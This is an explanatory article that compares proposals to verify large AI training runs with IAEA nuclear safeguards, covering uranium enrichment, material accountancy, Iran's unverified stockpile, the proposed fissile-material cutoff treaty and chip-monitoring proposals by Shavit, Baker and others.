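# Verifying AI training instead of finished models: the comparison with uranium enrichment and nuclear weapons

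## How fissile material and AI models are made

Verification of AI training is a proposed form of arms-control inspection. Governments, or a body acting for them, would check that developers follow agreed rules while training large AI models, instead of trying to find and inspect the finished models. The proposal borrows from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards inspectors work mostly at the plants where states produce and handle uranium and plutonium. Diplomats have also long discussed a cutoff treaty, which would ban producing these materials for weapons.

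Two papers from the spring of 2023 applied the idea to AI in some detail. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for monitoring the chips used for training. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined the record of nuclear inspections for lessons. Whether the comparison holds depends on how states make bombs and how companies make models.

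### From uranium ore to a weapon

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Uranium from the ground is not in that form, because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The other 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, which cannot do so by itself (IAEA, 2022). Mines and ore-processing plants usually ship natural uranium as a crude oxide called yellowcake.

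Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. This is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than one per cent. Modern plants usually use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form very fast in a cylinder. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe large numbers of them into cascades, where each stage takes in the output of the stage before.

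According to CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent. The IAEA classes uranium below 20 per cent as low enriched and uranium at or above 20 per cent as high enriched. A centrifuge slightly raises the share of uranium-235 in whatever uranium is fed into it, so the same types of centrifuges make both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium, as Shavit points out. To make uranium for weapons, the operator runs the centrifuges longer and arranges them differently.

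Most of the effort of enriching uranium for a weapon goes into the reactor-fuel stage. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235. To reach the 4 per cent used in reactor fuel, a plant must remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238. To get from there to 90 per cent, it must remove only about 167 more. (This ignores the uranium-235 that real plants lose in their waste, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU, instead of counting atoms.) This is why people worry about "breakout time", which is how long a country that already has an enrichment plant would need to make enough high enriched uranium for one weapon.

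The other route uses plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The used fuel is a highly radioactive mixture of uranium, plutonium and fission products. Reprocessing can separate out the plutonium chemically, without sorting isotopes, because plutonium and uranium are different elements. Civil operators also reprocess fuel, to recycle the plutonium in reactors. The IAEA classes high enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium as "direct use" material, because a bomb-maker could use either without further enrichment or more time in a reactor.

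Weapon builders then turn the fissile material into metal parts and combine them with the weapon's non-nuclear components. This stage is better known than producing the material and, by most accounts, easier. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, judged in 2001 that most states at the time could design an early-generation atomic bomb, and noted that several American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. It considered getting the fissile material the major technical barrier. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), also ranked producing the material as the most difficult step. The difficulty is largely industrial. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, from the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), observed that every enrichment technique until then had involved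 complex and expensive facilities.

A design on paper is a long way from a reliable weapon that an army would accept. The Carnegie Endowment thought building such a weapon would take a technical team with special facilities and financial support. Fissile material can also be stolen rather than produced, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Theft matters most for groups that could never build an enrichment plant.

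### From chips to a running model

Developers train large AI models on specialised chips, which differ from the graphics card in a gaming computer chiefly in how fast they can pass data to one another. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, with the power and cooling they need. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the largest known AI data centre in mid-2026 had computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, had 1.1 gigawatts of electrical power and cost about $35 billion. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that is still the common unit for such comparisons.

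A model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To predict what comes next in a piece of text, software converts the text into numbers and runs them through a great many multiplications with the weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, improves them. The chips process an enormous body of text, and at each step the software compares the model's predictions with the words that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large run makes thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months. Each update combines results from all the chips, so the chips need fast links between them.

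The loss measures the remaining error. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as showing how well the raw model can compress the information in text. A model at this stage can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, is any further training of existing weights. Much of it today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

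A training run is one continuous computation that produces or changes a model's weights, and a finished product may require several. It also requires a good deal of trial and error, which figures for the final run leave out. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who regards smaller experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly pre-training run.

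Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Some developers publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Inference needs far less communication between chips than training does, and Shavit notes that people can do it on consumer graphics cards.

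### The size of a current training run

Developers measure compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights used for each token (a piece of text a little shorter than a word), and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction.

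As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Lawmakers use round numbers such as 10^26 as compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies.

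The number of chips and the money needed for a given amount of FLOP depend on the speed of the chip. Epoch AI uses the H100's peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, but real runs reach only part of that. At 40 per cent of peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for just under four months. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs $140 million. A run the size of Grok 4's needs five times as much computation, which would take, for example, 100,000 chips nearly five months and cost $700 million. Newer chips would considerably reduce the number needed. These totals roughly agree with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, whose chart of Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026 puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

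Training runs have also become longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027.

Not every leading model is this large. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes fine-tuning. In reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that a model in the Claude Opus 4 series might have about 450 billion active weights and have been trained on about 60 tokens for each, using about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. The approximation above gives 7×10^25 FLOP for such a model. This is below Anthropic's limit, but Nesov had just revised the guess to fit that limit, so the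 agreement doesn't confirm the guess. For the pre-training run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, Nesov guesses 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

By the same guess, the finished model would fit on one large hard drive. If only one weight in eight is active for any given token, as Nesov assumes, the model has about 3.6 trillion weights in total, which take up about 7 terabytes at two bytes each.

### Checking a party that may cheat

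In verification, one party (the verifier) checks whether another (the inspected party, which Shavit calls the "Prover") is keeping a rule that it might gain by breaking. The two may be a regulator and a company, or two rival governments. Shavit also assumes that the inspected party is a "covert adversary", which will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption doesn't cover a government that is prepared to expel the inspectors and carry on in the open.

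Against a covert adversary, the verifier only has to make exposure likely enough that cheating is no longer attractive. The IAEA reasons the same way. It concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance, offers "credible assurances" instead, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter violations. Its standards cover both amount and timing. A significant quantity is the amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, and timely detection means finding a violation before anyone can use its product.

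Nuclear inspections begin with a declaration, in which the state lists what nuclear material it has and where. Anything the state was required to list but did not is undeclared, including activity at a declared site. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, the operator of a reactor under safeguards irradiates extra uranium without reporting it, then removes it with plutonium inside. Under its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the agency therefore looks for declared material going missing, unreported production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country.

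A state's declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a state declares three plants and a stock of uranium at each. Inspectors can test whether the declaration is correct by measuring the stocks and checking that each equals the opening stock plus additions minus removals, a method called material accountancy. These measurements cannot show whether the declaration is complete, because the state might have a fourth plant that it did not declare. In training slides, the IAEA ties correctness to assurance that declared material has not been diverted, and completeness to assurance that no undeclared material exists.

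Completeness is much harder to verify than correctness. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, inspectors cannot deal with it effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state, so they depend on the party they suspect. For decades they concentrated on correctness. Baker recounts that the older safeguards system centred on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though each of the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. The best-known case is Iraq, whose covert programme the IAEA uncovered in 1991. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify both correctness and completeness, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021).

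The IAEA's yearly results still reflect this distinction. In 2024, 137 states had both a standard agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of these states remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

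In AI, a declaration would list a developer's chips and training runs. It would be correct if the reported runs used the compute and data that the developer stated, and complete if no unlisted chips were training other models. Shavit's design needs both, because it aims to show that no forbidden run took place partly by establishing what the chips were doing instead. That works only if the verifier knows about enough of the chips.

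## Production and stocks in nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors monitor the production of fissile material because they generally cannot find finished weapons. They also count the uranium and plutonium that states already hold, and much of what they know about production comes from that count.

### Safeguards at an enrichment plant

Enrichment plants handle uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when warmed. It arrives in large steel cylinders, passes through the centrifuges as a gas and leaves in other cylinders. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how the IAEA keeps track of the uranium.

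The agency aims to detect if 75 kilograms of uranium-235 goes missing in natural, depleted or low enriched uranium, or 25 kilograms in high enriched uranium. (Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment.) It also looks for misuse of the plant, such as feeding in undeclared uranium or changing the pipes between centrifuges to produce high enriched uranium.

Verification begins before there is any uranium to measure. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the plant's location, purpose and capacity, how uranium will move through it, and where staff will measure the uranium. The national nuclear authority passes the answers to the IAEA. Since 1992 the agency's board has asked states to send preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a plant.

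Inspectors then check that the building matches the description. During construction they may visit every month, and in newer plants they have used a laser scanner to record the layout. They need to be able to walk the centrifuge halls from end to end, and Durst and colleagues advise designers not to put basements or concealed spaces next to the halls. Inspectors do not need to see inside the centrifuges, whose design is a commercial secret and would help anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon. Their photographs and drawings of sensitive areas normally stay at the plant, in an enclosure that the agency and the state seal jointly.

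Once the plant is running, most of the measuring happens in the cylinder store. Inspectors weigh a cylinder and hold a radiation detector against it to estimate how enriched the uranium is. They also measure the thickness of the steel, because it affects the detector's reading, and send some samples to a laboratory for more exact analysis. They choose which cylinders to measure at random, and for routine checks they choose enough to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a problem. Once a year they do a fuller stocktaking, which at a large plant may take ten inspectors five days.

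After measuring a cylinder, inspectors can put a seal on its valve. As long as the seal is intact, they have good reason to believe the contents have not changed. If it breaks, they lose what they call continuity of knowledge and have to measure again. Cameras help during the annual stocktaking, when an operator might otherwise swap or move cylinders.

Most plants do not allow cameras in the centrifuge halls, so inspectors visit them without warning, typically 4 to 14 times a year. They usually ask to be let in within two hours of notifying the national authorities. They compare the pipes with reference photographs and look for equipment that could add or remove uranium. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, which can pick up particles of highly enriched uranium that should not be there.

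### Making the numbers add up

All these measurements feed into material accountancy. Suppose that a plant receives 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium in a year, enriches it to 4 per cent, ships all the product and keeps the depleted uranium, which still contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235. The balance for uranium-235 might look like this:

| | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 3,000 |
| Received in natural uranium | +7,110 |
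| Shipped in enriched uranium | −4,917 |
| Stock that should be there | 5,193 |
| Stock that inspectors find | 5,163 |
| Material unaccounted for | 30 |

The sum works because centrifuges only sort atoms. They don't create or destroy uranium-235, and it decays far too slowly to matter, so every kilogram that came in must either have left or still be somewhere in the plant. (Nothing similar holds for model weights, since copying a file leaves the original where it was.)

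The missing 30 kilograms need not have been stolen, because some uranium sticks to pipes and filters and no instrument is perfect. According to Nuclear Engineering International, measurements with portable instruments typically have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 per cent, while laboratory analysis can reduce this to 0.1 to 1 per cent. In the example, an error of half a per cent in measuring the incoming uranium would be 36 kilograms. If the unexplained difference approached 75 kilograms, the agency might measure cylinders again and look for uranium left in the equipment. If that did not resolve it, the matter could go to the agency's board.

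This gets harder as plants get bigger. Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider a commercial plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, five to six times that of the plant in the example. At the same levels of enrichment, about 40 tonnes of uranium-235 would enter it each year. The 75 kilograms that inspectors hope to notice would be less than 0.2 per cent of that, which is close to the limit of the best laboratory measurements. An annual balance may also come too late. Goldston and colleagues calculate that such a plant could produce enough weapons-usable uranium for several bombs within a month if its operator rearranged part of the plant. They recommend instruments that run continuously without an inspector present.

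Accountancy alone therefore cannot verify production at a large plant, so inspectors also check the pipes and wipe surfaces for samples. Accountancy works much better for material that is not being moved or processed. A sealed cylinder of depleted uranium needs little more than an occasional check of the seal, and the IAEA monitors a great deal of material in storage. According to figures the American Nuclear Society published around 2021, 212,814 significant quantities of nuclear material were under safeguards, with 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras.

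### Iraq and undeclared sites

This accounting did not reveal Iraq's enrichment programme. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared there. They found no discrepancy because the declared fuel was all in place, while Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that this led governments to strengthen them considerably.

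The main result was the additional protocol. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, including making centrifuge parts and trading in enrichment equipment. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, on two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection and otherwise on 24 hours' notice. They can also take wipe samples at other places. These reports and inspections give them several ways to find a secret plant, because such a plant needs a supply of centrifuges, uranium and workers.

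Inspectors also depend on information they don't collect themselves. Baker notes that national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, pass on tips about suspicious sites.

Baker (2023) found no known major failure of safeguards in states that had an additional protocol. That is encouraging, although any plant that is still secret would be missing from the record. The protocol is also voluntary, and a state can stop applying it.

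### Iran's missing uranium

Iran did so in February 2021. Since then the IAEA has been unable to visit the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. But inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, and in April 2021 they verified that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent, as Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* recounts.

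Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attacks began, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. For the remaining 8 kilograms, the agency relied on Iran's own information and the plants' past operating records.

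At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. Dividing by the significant quantity of 25 kilograms gives between ten and eleven, which fits the figure of ten weapons in KiprInform's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections of all nuclear sites*. The uranium would need only a little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. A plant must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to reach that grade, and it has already removed about 988 of them at 60 per cent.

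The inspectors have not been able to check this stock since. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. It agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections in September but cancelled it in November. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

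In the summer, the inspectors' return briefly looked possible. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) described a memorandum that would require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. A few days later, according to AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026), American officials announced that Iran would invite the inspectors back. But in September four Western governments complained in a joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the IAEA had received no information about any of Iran's declared facilities or material during the latest reporting period.

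Little had changed by late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant and the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. By then, Iran was linking the inspectors' return to a wider agreement, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency also still doesn't know exactly where one Iranian enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had also been attacked.

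In the balance above, inspectors have a good figure for the opening stock but none for anything after it. KiprInform reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of the 60 per cent uranium survived. If Iran eventually showed inspectors 350 kilograms, they could measure it accurately but would still have to find out whether the other 91 kilograms had been buried under rubble, moved to another site or put through more centrifuges. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) described the task of rebuilding a full picture as long and difficult, and former officials told Furlong much the same in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* (2026).

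Inspectors know roughly how much uranium they are looking for, but the June 2025 figure is an upper limit on the 60 per cent stock only if Iran has not been enriching since, which the IAEA cannot verify either. Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent, containing at most 300 kilograms of uranium-235, and it could use this to make more high enriched uranium if it had enough working centrifuges. Inspectors therefore need to know about production to keep the stock figure up to date, and they can't notice production they have missed without knowing about the stock.

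### The proposed cutoff treaty

Iran's safeguards agreement covers all its nuclear material because Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The five states the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) do not have to put all their material under safeguards. Neither do India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. These countries have made large amounts of fissile material without inspectors watching.

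A cutoff treaty would bring some of their activities under inspection. President Clinton proposed one to the UN General Assembly in September 1993. According to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, he proposed ending the production of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium for nuclear explosives or outside international safeguards. The General Assembly endorsed negotiations that December. The task then went to the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that decides by consensus.

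The Conference asked the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find out what its members could agree to negotiate. Shannon (1995) reported in *The Shannon Mandate* that they had agreed to negotiate a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty". The treaty would ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices.

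The ban would cover only production for weapons, so states could still enrich uranium for power stations and reprocess used fuel for civil reactors. Inspectors would need to visit enrichment and reprocessing plants to check that material from working plants did not go into weapons, much as they already do in other countries, and that closed plants had not restarted. They would also have to follow new material after it left the plant, since a state could otherwise make plutonium for a civil reactor and later put it in a bomb. Submarines complicate this because some navies run reactors on highly enriched uranium, which the treaty would not forbid, and don't want inspectors looking at the fuel.

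Shannon did not get agreement on whether the treaty should cover material that states had already made. The report (Conference on Disarmament, 1995) records that some delegations thought the mandate allowed discussion of future production only. Others thought it also covered past production, and still others wanted to discuss issues beyond production. The Conference adopted the mandate in March 1995 anyway and left the disagreement to the negotiations.

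Supporters of a narrow treaty wanted one that could get under way. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, they aimed to permanently cap military production by the five recognised nuclear powers and to begin some inspection of India, Israel and Pakistan. Further measures could follow once there was more confidence. A narrow treaty is also much easier to verify. If the rule is only that production must stop, inspectors don't need to know whether a country has 10 tonnes of plutonium in its weapons programme or 100.

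Pakistan is the best-known opponent of a treaty that would stop only future production. In a 2025 statement to the United Nations, it argued that leaving out existing stocks would preserve present inequalities, because those stocks could be used to make thousands of new weapons, and it called such a proposal "cost-free for its proponents". In another statement that year, it said that such a treaty would not contribute to disarmament. The argument is convenient for Pakistan, which wants to go on producing and whose main concern is India, whose stocks it regards as a threat. But Pakistan is correct that a country with a large stock could obey such a treaty completely and still build more warheads.

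The American complaint against China gives Pakistan's argument some unintended support. According to *STRAT VIEW 2026* (2026), from the Pakistani research institute CISS, the United States pointed out at the Conference in 2026 that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. So a ban on future production would mostly put into law what the other four already do.

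The Conference has made little progress in three decades. In August 1998, a few months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, it agreed to set up a negotiating committee based on Shannon's report, according to the Acronym Institute. The committee met only briefly, and the Conference did not revive it the following year. A programme of work agreed in 2009 also put the treaty first, but negotiations did not follow. In 2014 and 2015, experts from 25 states met to discuss what a treaty might contain. They were instructed to make recommendations but not negotiate, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. There was still no treaty in late 2026. Pakistan held the Conference's last presidency of that year, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan assumes Presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026).

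### Reconstructing past production

If a treaty covered existing stocks, each state would have to declare how much material it had made, and inspectors would need a way to check the figure decades later. Operating records help, but a state could falsify them. Physical evidence is harder to alter, and researchers have developed methods of analyzing it, called nuclear archaeology.

Many of the reactors that made plutonium for weapons contain graphite. As a reactor runs, neutrons change the isotope ratios of trace elements in the graphite, such as boron. Scientists can measure these ratios to estimate how many neutrons passed through the graphite over the reactor's lifetime, and from that how much plutonium the reactor made. The depleted uranium left behind by an enrichment plant gives some indication of how much enriched uranium the plant produced.

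In 1992, for example, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. After plutonium is separated from used fuel, one of its isotopes gradually decays into another element, americium, so a chemist can use the amount of americium to estimate when the separation took place. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in different years. This was good evidence that the declaration was false, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing.

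Even a good estimate of production may be too uncertain to rule out a large hidden stock. Suppose a country has made 50 tonnes of plutonium and inspectors can reconstruct the total to within 3 per cent. The uncertainty is 1.5 tonnes, enough for nearly 190 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium. The same percentage error would hardly matter for a country that had made only 50 kilograms. These methods are therefore most useful for checking small programmes and for detecting large false declarations about big ones. They also give only the amount produced, so inspectors still have to find out where the plutonium went, and in a nuclear-armed state much of it will be inside warheads.

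### Counting missiles instead of warheads

Warheads are hard to find because they are small. Some have been small enough to fire from an artillery gun, and a country can keep them in any guarded building. The fissile material gives off some radiation, but a detector has to be fairly close to pick it up, and heavy metal shielding can block most of the radiation from uranium. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the contents of a storeroom.

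When a country presents an object as a warhead, an inspector has to decide whether it is real, but a convincing measurement can reveal too much about the weapon. The energies of the gamma rays indicate which isotopes are present, and the neutrons indicate roughly how much plutonium there is. States keep these details secret from their rivals, and they also have a duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries make nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main problems for negotiators, who need a system that works without exposing classified information.

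Engineers have worked on instruments that take the detailed measurement internally and display only a yes or a no. Both sides then have to trust the instrument. The host wants to be sure that it doesn't store or transmit the data, while the inspector wants to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show a yes. Both have to examine the device, and neither can keep it out of the other's sight for long without raising suspicion.

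American and Soviet negotiators mostly avoided the problem by limiting things that were easier to see. Their SALT I agreement of 1972 stopped the construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and each side checked the other with satellites and other intelligence. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It gave inspectors access to missile bases and to the sites where the two countries destroyed the missiles. Banning a whole class made checking easier, because finding one such missile after the deadline would show a violation.

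START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection protocol was 74 pages long, but inspectors mostly did not have to examine the warheads, because the treaty counted an agreed number for each type of missile. A missile counted as carrying ten warheads used up ten of the 6,000, however many it actually carried.

These arrangements worked fairly well for what they covered. Baker found no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START I or its successor, New START, and notes that the inspections mostly involved simple measurements. The INF Treaty nevertheless collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of breaking it. Mayhew and colleagues write that by April 2026 the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired with nothing to replace it.

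Even at their strictest, the treaties limited only the warheads on missiles and bombers that were ready for use. Either country could take a warhead off a missile and store it, after which it no longer counted towards the limit and inspectors did not look for it.

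## The argument for verifying training

Anyone who wants a verified agreement on AI faces a choice like the one between counting warheads and counting missiles. Inspectors could try to find and examine finished models, or they could watch the data centres where developers train them. The case for watching training has five premises:

1. The most dangerous capabilities come from very large training runs.
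2. Such runs are costly and leave physical traces.
3. Anyone who holds the finished weights can copy and hide them at almost no cost.
4. Checking stocks of weights therefore gives little assurance.
5. Controlling the creation of dangerous models prevents most of the harm.

The conclusion is that a verifier should check training.

This argument is a reconstruction, and its proponents defend some of these points much better than others. If weights are easy to copy, inspectors shouldn't rely on counting copies, and if large training runs are conspicuous, inspectors can watch those instead. But if small runs could produce equally dangerous models, or if most of the harm came from existing models, inspectors could watch every large data centre in the world and still miss the threat.

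### Shavit and Baker in 2023

In March 2023, Shavit warned that once someone had trained a model illegally, they could copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards. Stopping this through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit considered ethically unacceptable. Shavit therefore focused instead on whether and how developers create the most dangerous models.

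Shavit also wanted to avoid restricting useful AI. Training runs for good and criminal purposes need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so a government that cannot tell them apart may restrict both. Shavit's example was the American decision in October 2022 to stop selling high-performance chips to China, partly for fear that China would use them for weapons or human rights abuses. If the two governments could agree on acceptable uses and verify compliance, they might be able to lift some restrictions.

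To check what a training run is for, inspectors need to know more than its size. One of Shavit's sample rules would forbid developers from training a model past a set score on agreed tests if it had received more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code. To enforce such rules, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the chips' logs with the developer's records.

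Shavit acknowledged that the system is useful only as long as the most advanced models need large-scale training, and that it does not cover small runs, including the fine-tuning of existing models. He also noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, many without the security features the design needs.

A month later, Baker asked whether states would tolerate this kind of inspection. For each likely objection, Baker looked for a nuclear case in which states had accepted something at least as bad. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Developers might not want inspectors near their models, but under New START the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing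 their design.

Baker roughly estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million. AI inspections could also start small, as nuclear inspections did when the first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors.

Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no larger than those nuclear inspectors had managed. One necessary preparation is inventing an affordable way to check what a chip has computed without exposing the model, the data or the code. Baker acknowledged that nuclear inspectors have never had to do anything like this. So the nuclear record is fairly good evidence that states would accept such a method if it existed, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can build one.

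Even a good verification method leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. An article in War on the Rocks describes monitoring training compute as the most straightforward verifiable limit on advanced AI, but cites the difficulties of the 1963 test-ban talks. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections would make up for this. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

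### Later proposals

Researchers have since mostly kept the argument and worked on how to put it into practice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check each other, and take up Shavit's idea of rerunning parts of a developer's declared work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from the IAEA's distinction between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. They apply it to training models and to running them on a large scale, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months.

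*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would limit the total compute of training runs and initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. According to the paper, verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

Estimates of when the technology could be ready differ a good deal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying compliance with rules for data centres appears possible within a few years, with a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For meters built into chips, it cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years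 for the new chips to become common, or about 6 to 8 years in all.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the quicker scheme would not have to wait for a new generation of chips to replace the old one. It would add monitoring equipment to data centres and build one jointly trusted data centre for the analysis.

### How well the premises hold up

Large training runs have generally produced more capable models, but Shavit noted that nobody could yet reliably predict a model's capabilities from the size of its run. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of pre-training is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. They use it partly because existing laws do, and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference.

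The link between size and danger also weakens with time. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) expect each new capability to start with a few rich developers and then spread as better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce. On this view, controls on compute affect when people get a capability and who gets it first more than whether they ever get it.

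The draft treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms to slow this down. Verifying that restriction would be very different from verifying training. Developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

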